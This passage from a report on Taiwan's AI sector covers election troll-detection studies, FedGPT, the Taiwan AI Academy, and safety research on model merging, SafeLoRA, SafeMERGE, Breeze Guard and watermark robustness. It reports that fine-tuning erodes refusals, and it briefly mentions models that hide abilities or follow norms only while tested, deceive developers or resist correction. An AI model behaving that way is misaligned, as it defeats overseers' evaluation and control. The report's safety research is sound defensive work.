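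Tu put the probability of such a match at 1.9 in a million and called it less likely than being struck by lightning. It is slightly higher than the odds he gave for lightning, which were between one in 700,000 and one in a million. Rare matches will also occur by chance in a large forum. There are about 50 million pairs among 10,000 accounts, and chance alone would link 95 of them at that rate. Chance is a poor explanation for 100 accounts moving together, but a shared interest could explain it. Supporters of a politician read the same threads, react to the same news and often take their lunch breaks at the same time.

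### The 2024 election

Taiwan held presidential and legislative elections on 13 January 2024. Lai Ching-te of the governing Democratic Progressive Party ran for president against Hou Yu-ih of the Kuomintang and Ko Wen-je of the Taiwan People's Party. Taiwan AI Labs published weekly reports on "troll groups", its name for clusters of accounts whose activity is suspiciously synchronised.

Taiwan AI Labs counted 3,495 troll accounts on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and PTT in the week to 6 January. They wrote 41,733 of 2.2 million comments (1.9%), according to the front page of the lab's *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024). The body of the report gives 35,895 of 1.5 million (2.4%) and doesn't explain the difference. Both shares are small, but the accounts concentrated on a few pages. The lab attributed 21% of the comments on outgoing president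 Tsai Ing-wen's Facebook page to troll groups, compared with 7% on Lai's, 3% on Ko's and 2% on Hou's. Two groups with a combined 609 accounts wrote four-fifths of the troll comments on Tsai's page.

The lab linked this activity to China by comparing what the groups wrote with what Chinese state media published. It gave the two big Facebook groups similarity scores of 42.6% and 37.2%. A few days earlier, it had found that troll groups followed state media when they changed their main line of attack, the Taipei Times reported.

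But Chinese media and Taiwanese critics of the DPP often use the same domestic stories. One attack began in Taiwan's legislature on 2 January, when KMT legislators raised questions about DPP members who held shares in Medigen, a Taiwanese vaccine maker. Troll groups on PTT took up the story, and Chinese state media joined in on 3 January.

Other groups fit the idea of a campaign by Beijing even less well. The group that shared the most links had 575 accounts and mainly criticised the Chinese Communist Party. One of the two big Facebook groups attacked both the DPP and the KMT and also posted "go Taiwan team!", which sounds like support for Lai. The lab interpreted such mixtures as an attempt to divide Taiwanese society, but its method may have grouped keen supporters of rival parties together. A TikTok "troll group" of three accounts was busiest around noon on weekdays and mostly cheered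 for Ko, so it could have been three fans. The lab also found fake accounts that used a mistaken missile alert to promote the government.

Another case involved AI-made videos called "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen". The political scientist Austin Wang pointed them out on 9 January, and the lab found that most of the YouTube accounts behind them had been created in the previous four days and had posted nothing else. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing (part II)* describes the same burst of new accounts, with profile pictures copied from other people. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau traced some of the Facebook pages that boosted the videos to operators in countries such as Cambodia and Myanmar. This is much stronger evidence than similar wording, though it does not identify who paid for the videos.

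### Who is behind the accounts

Synchronised behaviour can show that a set of accounts deserves investigation, but showing that one person controls them requires login addresses, device records or payments, which usually only the platforms or the police can obtain. In 2022, Tu avoided the popular labels for paid trolls, said that Chinese payment was very hard to prove, and noted that some coordinated groups were only promoting entertainment programmes. He was more confident in the later podcast, saying "we believe" that accounts attacking a Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan were Chinese trolls.

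His estimates of scale also vary widely. At a Taiwan FactCheck Center forum in March 2023, Tu said only one in four online messages about Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan came from a real account. The election report put troll comments at about 2%. The events and platforms may differ, but a gap this large needs an explanation before anyone uses either figure to measure foreign influence.

Researchers elsewhere have tested behavioural detection on accounts whose origin was already known. *Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs* (2022) reports a score of 91% for separating Russian trolls from ordinary Twitter users in the 2016 American election, meaning that the program ranked a random troll above a random user 91% of the time. Because trolls are rare, even a good detector can flag more ordinary people than trolls. If 1% of 10,000 accounts were trolls, a detector that caught 90%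 of them and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would flag 90 trolls and 495 ordinary people. Wang Ming-hung, a computer scientist at National Chung Cheng University, told the Taiwan FactCheck Center that missing some accounts is acceptable but wrongly accusing people is not.

Independent groups have confirmed that coordinated networks exist in Taiwan. The American firm Graphika found more than 800 Facebook profiles spreading videos from a persona called "Agitate Taiwan", the Taipei Times reported in December 2023. This finding supports the lab's general claim but does not test its list of accounts. Thomson Foundation's *AI and Disinformation in Taiwan's 2024 Election* uses the lab's own data, so it does not test the list independently either. In *Taiwan Counters FIMI*, the research group IORG has called for transparent ways to validate such studies. A platform could validate the lab's work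 by comparing the lab's account groups with login records and publishing the error rate.

The effect on voters is harder still to measure. Taiwan News reported that analysts at Doublethink Lab, another Taiwanese organisation, said after the election that they struggled to separate real opinion from manipulation. In *Fake Factory*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 16 practitioners and experts, Florian Schneider warns that the language of warfare may antagonise people who sincerely hold the disputed views. Taiwan AI Labs should take that risk seriously, since it receives public money and many of the accounts it calls trolls criticise the government.

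Generative AI has made the work harder since 2024. Tu said that troll accounts used to be easy to spot because they had no profile or picture, but now they have both, along with a posting history, and can answer questions. He thinks AI can still recognise them by their activity. Some operators are less careful. The OECD's *AI-Generated Social Media Accounts Used in Political Defense Incident in Taiwan* (2026) describes accounts traced to Indonesia that posted identical defences of the Taipei mayor's son in September 2026, some of which openly labelled themselves as AI. Tu wants governments to tax platforms that fail to remove manipulation, as they might tax carbon emissions, because the platforms earn revenue from fake traffic.

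### FedGPT

The lab launched FedGPT, its language-model platform, in January 2024. According to Tu, the lab trains the model on licensed data, and a customer then tunes it further on its own premises. Despite the platform's name, this process has little to do with averaging hospital updates.

National Dong Hwa University used FedGPT to build an administrative assistant from more than 5,000 of its documents. Its president complained that foreign chatbots confused the university with Donghua University in Shanghai. University officials expect the assistant to save 125 workdays a semester on international students' health insurance questions alone, the Taipei Times reported. Tamkang University offered a FedGPT certificate to 100 students, with online courses and six workshops that required no programming, according to Tamkang Times' *Taiwan AI Labs and TKU Launch FedGPT Certification Program*.

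The Federated Learning Alliance supplied FedGPT with 100 billion tokens of text and with certificates that its algorithm is trustworthy. Tu recommends third-party evaluation for others, but these certificates don't qualify because he founded Taiwan AI Labs and heads the alliance.

### The Taiwan AI Academy

The Academy grew out of a group's visits to more than twenty manufacturers in 2017, during which it used AI to help with production problems. James Liao (then president of Academia Sinica), Harvard computer scientist H. T. Kung and Academia Sinica researcher Sheng-Wei Chen led the group. They concluded that Taiwanese industry urgently needed people with AI skills, according to the Academy's *About Us*. Chen became the Academy's chief executive and has since died. A non-profit foundation runs the school, which is connected to Academia Sinica mainly through its founders.

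In 2022 the Academy started a strategy programme for chief executives, an industry programme and an advanced technical programme. That year Kung also taught a short course on AI accelerators, the chips that speed up AI calculations. The Academy has since added workshops on generative AI, a summer camp for high-school students and a certificate in AI literacy for professionals, according to Taiwan AI Academy's *About AIA*.

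Taiwan AI Academy's *AI in Taiwan* reports 11,496 trainees from 2,157 companies in 129 programmes, or about five people per company. The Academy also lists 714 industry cases, including a sorter for semiconductor defects and a system that detects tired drivers. Judging whether the training worked would require data on how many of the systems companies still use a year later, and whether similar companies without trainees did worse.

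Governance and safety seem to be a small part of the teaching. The Academy's timeline for 2024 has nine entries, including a memorial lecture for Chen on trust in AI and an item on new rules in the European Union and the United States. Most of the rest are about industry, trade or professional skills. But a list of events is only a rough guide to what thousands of trainees learned in class.

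## Technical safety research and the people who do it

Taiwan's best-known public language models are foreign models with further training, so local developers need to know how that training affects the safety behavior Meta or Google built in. Researchers at NTU have studied this. Other Taiwanese work covers local fraud, deepfakes and data protection. The people who do this work meet mostly at cybersecurity events, though Taipei also has a small reading group on AI safety in the stricter sense.

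### What fine-tuning does to a safe model

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning a model on a new task can make it refuse them less reliably, even when the new data are harmless. The usual remedy is to mix safety examples into the new data, but companies rarely publish the examples they used, and substitutes written by another model tend to be worse.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tried a remedy that needs no safety data. Four of the six authors, including Hung-yi Lee, are at NTU and the other two at Intel. They fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way and then took a weighted average of its parameters before and after:

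θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_original + λ θ_fine-tuned

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If a parameter was 0.2 in the original model and 0.6 after fine-tuning, λ = 0.5 gives 0.4. The arithmetic is similar to federated learning, except that both sets of parameters come from one model at different times. The team tried nine values of λ, from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the one that did best on the new task.

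The main experiments used three models: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. The team fine-tuned each on four tasks, three times per task, and then gave it 520 harmful instructions from a public test set, AdvBench. A separate program, WildGuard, judged whether each answer was harmful. Llama 3 produced the clearest results:

| New task | Harmful answers, original | After fine-tuning | After merging |
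|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0% | 4.25% | 0.64% |
| Answering patients' questions | 0% | 30.06% | 0.32% |
| Writing code | 0% | 2.25% | 0.71% |
| Using software tools | 0% | 0.83% | 0.77% |

On the medical task, fine-tuning raised the number of harmful answers from zero to about 156 out of 520, and merging reduced it to fewer than two. The merged model also matched doctors' real answers slightly better than the fine-tuned one did, so merging did not reduce performance. The recovery was less complete on a second set of 330 instructions, where the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.2% to 38.9% after fine-tuning and fell to 4.1% after merging.

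The 30% figure comes from one model on one task, and the other two models changed much less. Gemma's rate on the medical task rose only from 0.6% to 1.4%, and merging cut it to 1.2%. Gemma became slightly safer on AdvBench after fine-tuning on reasoning, so the paper's claim that fine-tuning made every model less safe in every setting is too strong.

The tests also used only direct requests, so a merged model that refuses a plainly worded request might still comply with a disguised one. No model tested had more than 9 billion parameters, but TAIDE's 12-billion-parameter version is not much larger. Averaging two sets of weights takes very little computing power, so a hospital or ministry that has fine-tuned a small model has little reason not to try it, preferably choosing λ by testing for safety as well as performance.

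### Merging only some of the layers

Averaging the whole model also undoes useful changes in layers where fine-tuning did no harm. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical University of Munich and IBM, therefore merges only selected layers.

For each layer, they subtract the weights of the raw model from those of the version that its developer trained to be a safe assistant, and treat the difference as a safe direction. They then use cosine similarity to measure how closely the layer's fine-tuning changes follow that direction. The score is 1 when two sets of changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a layer scores below a threshold, typically between 0.6 and 0.8, they average it with the same layer of a second model that they have fine-tuned on safety examples. They leave the other layers unchanged.

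The test for unsafe layers comes from SafeLoRA, a 2024 method whose authors include Chia-Mu Yu of National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University (NYCU). SafeLoRA uses the same safe direction but corrects the fine-tuning changes themselves instead of blending in a second model. The Munich and IBM team compared the methods on several models. For Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned on school mathematics, they found:

| Version | Correct mathematics answers | Harmful answers |
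|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.6% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 77.0% | 22.1% |
| Whole model merged, as at NTU | 65.7% | 17.7% |
| SafeLoRA | 78.1% | 19.4% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.4% | 10.1% |

This is one of the larger gaps. For Llama 3.1 on the same task, whole-model merging gave 77.1% correct and 13.5% harmful answers, while SafeMERGE gave 78.5% and 8.8%. SafeMERGE also has one advantage in this comparison, because it relies on a set of safety examples that the NTU method was designed to do without.

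Another experiment supports the idea that direction matters more than distance. When the team picked the layers that had moved furthest, regardless of direction, Llama 3.1's mathematics score fell from 78% to 42%, and the model still gave about twice as many harmful answers as with the cosine test.

### TS-Bench and Breeze Guard

A model can refuse every request on an English-language safety test and still fail to recognise a scam that most people in Taiwan would. In one common scam, the caller says a shop has mistakenly charged the victim in instalments, and that the victim can cancel the instalments at a cash machine. Cash machines cannot do this, and the victim ends up transferring money to the caller.

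MediaTek Research, the research arm of the chip designer, released a test for such cases in March 2026 and a model that screens what users type. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes both. Two of the five authors were interns with NTU addresses.

The test, TS-Bench, has 400 prompts. Half are harmful and fall into six categories: scams, unlawful financial advice, medical misinformation, gender discrimination, hatred of ethnic and social groups, and political manipulation. The other half are harmless but cover similar subjects, so a filter that reacts only to keywords could treat a harmful prompt and its harmless partner alike. For example, one harmful prompt spreads the rumour that eating shrimp with lemon juice produces arsenic, and its partner explains that it doesn't.

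The screening model, Breeze Guard, has 8 billion parameters. It starts from Breeze 2, which MediaTek Research had made by training Llama 3 further on traditional Chinese text. The team built the safety training data in four steps:

1. Experts wrote examples for each category, with harmless counterparts.
2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated more than 12,000 variations. The team chose it partly because several other models refused to write harmful examples, even for safety research.
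3. Another model labelled the prompts, and the team filtered out duplicates and doubtful cases.
4. People reviewed a large part of what was left.

Each prompt went into the training set twice, once with a written explanation before the verdict and once with the verdict alone. Users can therefore choose between a slower model that writes an explanation and a faster one that does not.

Hsu and colleagues compared Breeze Guard with a single general safety model, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, which is the same size. They compared the models by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

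| Test | Granite Guardian | Breeze Guard with reasons | Breeze Guard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Bench overall | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Scams | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Unlawful financial advice | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Medical misinformation | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gender discrimination | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Hatred of groups | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Political manipulation | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
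| ToxicChat (English) | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| AegisSafetyTest (English) | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The difference on scams is very large. A model that raised no false alarms but caught only about one scam in ten would score about 0.18. Taiwanese banks and shopping sites therefore have a strong reason to test any imported filter on local messages before using it.

Granite Guardian got a perfect score in the politics category, although the authors had expected foreign models to miss Taiwanese political insults such as "Green Taliban", a term for supporters of the governing party. Each category has only about 33 harmful prompts, so one or two answers can account for a gap like that between 1.00 and 0.97.

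The Breeze Guard paper argues that a safety model must learn local culture in its general training, because fine-tuning on safety examples cannot add it later. As evidence, it reports that the general-purpose version of Breeze 2 recognised two Taiwanese slurs that IBM's equivalent missed. But Breeze Guard was also trained on 12,000 examples in the same six categories as the test, and Granite Guardian was not. Fine-tuning Granite on those examples would show how much of the gain comes from Breeze 2's knowledge of Taiwan. If Granite caught up, other countries could build local filters far more cheaply than MediaTek did.

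Breeze Guard classifies single user prompts and does not check a chatbot's answers. It would not have caught the CKIP model's mistake about National Day, because the question was harmless.

### Deepfakes, watermarks and protected data

Chia-Mu Yu, the SafeLoRA co-author, is an associate professor of electrical engineering at NYCU and lists AI safety and security as his field. He is also affiliated with the Taiwan AICoE and co-wrote an account of the AI Basic Act with other members. His work is therefore the most direct link between technical safety research and official policy.

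Jun-Cheng Chen leads the Artificial Intelligence and Image Understanding Lab at Academia Sinica. The lab lists deepfake detection and AI security among its six research areas. Its security work includes testing the robustness of watermarks, which are hidden signals that mark a picture as AI-made or identify its owner. Cropping or compressing a picture can destroy its watermark, so researchers alter marked images and check whether a detector can still read the signal. The lab also studies backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

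One of the lab's papers for a 2026 computer vision conference is about evaluating "concept erasure", the attempt to remove an image generator's ability to depict something, such as a real person's face. Much as with refusals in language models, the generator may stop responding to the obvious request but still be able to produce the picture. Safety is only part of the lab's work, which also includes robot perception and image editing.

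NTU's trustworthy AI project of 2022–2025, under the computer scientist Hsin-Hsi Chen, was even broader. In its project summary, NTU promises technology that is both trustworthy and effective, demonstrated with a general-purpose assistant. Most of the listed components improve the assistant's performance through clearer speech, sharper images, object detection, reading signs in photographs and better prompts. The exception protects data from unauthorised training by making small changes to each item, so that a model trained on the altered data performs badly on normal data. Chia-Hung Yuan and Shan-Hung Wu of NTHU had published this method, NTGA, in 2021.

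### Forums and talks

On 25 January 2024, Academia Sinica's cybersecurity centre held a morning forum on TAIDE and AI safety, *可信任AI對話引擎與AI安全論壇*. It was one of the earlier Taiwanese events with "AI safety" in its title.

In *Academia Sinica Service LLM Wisdom*, at the Taiwan AI Academy's 2023 conference, Yennun Huang, director of Academia Sinica's information technology research centre, discussed an assistant for Academia Sinica's administrative staff. The assistant looks up relevant documents before it answers, and his team wanted it to tell users when those documents did not contain the answer. The 2025 conference included *AI Safety in Action*, a panel on managing "real-world risks". One of the panellists was Wei-Chen Chiu of NYCU, a computer vision specialist.

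The largest of these events is the Advanced AI Safety Forum, which an NTU research centre and the Taiwan AICoE organise. NTU IoX Center's *Advanced AI Safety Forum (2026)* (2026) lists a full day of speakers for the second forum, on 28 August 2026, from government cybersecurity bodies, an accounting firm, a life insurer and four banking groups. Their subjects were mainly compliance, security and the use of AI in finance. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was to give the keynote on "red lines" and the national security risks of advanced AI.

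Banks have good reason to attend because they already use AI to handle customers' money and must answer to a regulator. But such a programme attracts security officers and compliance managers, and offers little to a student who wants to learn whether a model is hiding its abilities during testing.

Taiwan's first effective altruism conference, held in Taipei on 1 August 2026, was for a different audience. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most useful ways to do good, and many AI safety researchers abroad entered the field through it. *EA Summit* (2026) listed AI safety alongside global health and animal welfare, and required no previous knowledge. The programme in Effective Altruism Taiwan's *EA Summit Taiwan* also included a careers workshop and a discussion of Taiwan's possible role in these problems. The conference could bring newcomers to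 AI safety, but it was not a research meeting.

### Audrey Tang and public deliberation

Audrey Tang, the former digital minister, is Taiwan's best-known voice on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. Tang asks the public which values these systems should act on.

In a conversation on SayIt, an archive of public transcripts, Tang explained the "alignment assemblies" in Taipei and Tainan. Organisers spent a month asking people online how they felt about generative AI. They then invited those who had made good points to meet in person for a day and work out what they expected of an AI system's answers. Software called Talk to the City lets others explore the arguments afterwards. The final step is to train new models on the agreed norms.

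Tang has also compared AI safety to cybersecurity. In a discussion transcribed by MODA, Tang called for emergency teams to deal with failures after a model's release, and for open red-teaming, in which outsiders look for a model's weaknesses. More recently, Tang and Caroline Green of Oxford have promoted a "6-Pack of Care". *Reimagining AI Alignment for Humans, SXSW London 2026* (Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, 2026) presents it as an approach based on cooperation instead of top-down control.

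In November 2024, Tang attended the San Francisco meeting of the network of national AI safety institutes to explain how Taiwan deals with harm from synthetic content. Tang left hopeful that large companies and open-source developers would share safety tools. Taiwan is not one of the network's ten founding members, which include Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

Assemblies are a sensible way to decide what a chatbot should say on a disputed subject, and they have more legitimacy than a company's private rulebook. They do not help with a model that has learned to follow the agreed norms only while someone is testing it, which is a technical problem that Tang's proposals do not address.

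### Does Taiwan have an AI safety community?

A research community needs people who work mainly on the subject, regular meetings, training for newcomers and dedicated funding. For AI safety in the strict sense, some members should also study loss of control, in which advanced AI acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot easily correct or stop it.

*In-person AI safety communities*, a worldwide directory maintained by the volunteer group Alignment Ecosystem Development, listed an active NTU AI Safety Reading Group in Taipei in March 2026. Students and alumni run the group, which holds bi-weekly reading sessions and intensive workshops based on ARENA, a London programme that teaches the programming skills used in safety research. The workshops are the closest thing Taiwan has to a training route. They can prepare students for research, but students then need a supervisor, and the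 most likely supervisors work on security, images or language models in general.

Researchers can also go abroad. In October 2025, Cheng-Chun Lee, who works on the safety of Google's Gemini models, gave a talk at NTU on methods for shaping a model's behaviour. He also told students about his path from Taiwan to Switzerland, according to the computer science department's announcement (NTU CSIE, 2025).

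Whether Taiwan has dedicated AI safety researchers depends on how AI safety is defined. If it includes security and keeping models from giving harmful answers, Yu qualifies, as do parts of the groups around Hung-yi Lee and Jun-Cheng Chen. They publish at leading international conferences, and the Munich and IBM team took its test for unsafe layers from SafeLoRA and used the NTU method for comparison. If AI safety covers only loss of control, none of these groups would qualify based on the work described above.

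Funding is divided the same way. The NSTC earmarks money for its Safe AI theme, but mainly for the broader kind of work. A team that wanted to study whether agents resist correction could apply under Agentic AI, but it would compete with teams building more capable agents.

Taiwan's safety research is weakest on loss of control. The merging studies measure whether a model refuses harmful requests from users, and Breeze Guard measures whether a model recognises them. Neither tests whether a model deceives its developers or works around the limits they set. The methods might still be useful for studying these problems. If fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, it might also undo training against deception, and the NTU team could test this by changing only the questions in its experiment.

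Tokyo is well ahead of Taiwan in AI safety. AI Safety Tokyo has met since 2022, at first weekly, for discussions its organisers compare to a university seminar. The directory now describes it as Japan's main AI safety community, with a monthly study group. The directory also lists the AI Alignment Network, whose members in universities and industry promote alignment research in Japan and nearby countries. Japan has also had a government AI safety institute since 2024.

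Hong Kong is a closer match. The University of Hong Kong has a student group, but the citywide group, AI Safety Hong Kong, is new. Its *AI Safety HK Social 1 Reading Group 1* (2026) announced the group's first meeting for 14 May 2026, with an essay by Anthropic's chief executive as the reading. AI Safety Hong Kong says the second meeting was about models that become more capable without becoming better aligned. The Taipei group was running technical workshops by then, so it may be slightly ahead in training.

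Taiwan probably has no national AI safety institute. Yu and colleagues reviewed the country's AI governance bodies in June 2026 and named the AIEC, which tests models, but no such institute. Governments announce these institutes, and an AI safety researcher affiliated with the Taiwan AICoE would be unlikely to leave one out. The same reasoning is much weaker for research on loss of control, because a doctoral student or a few engineers at a chip company could be working on it without a website, a grant or an entry in any directory.
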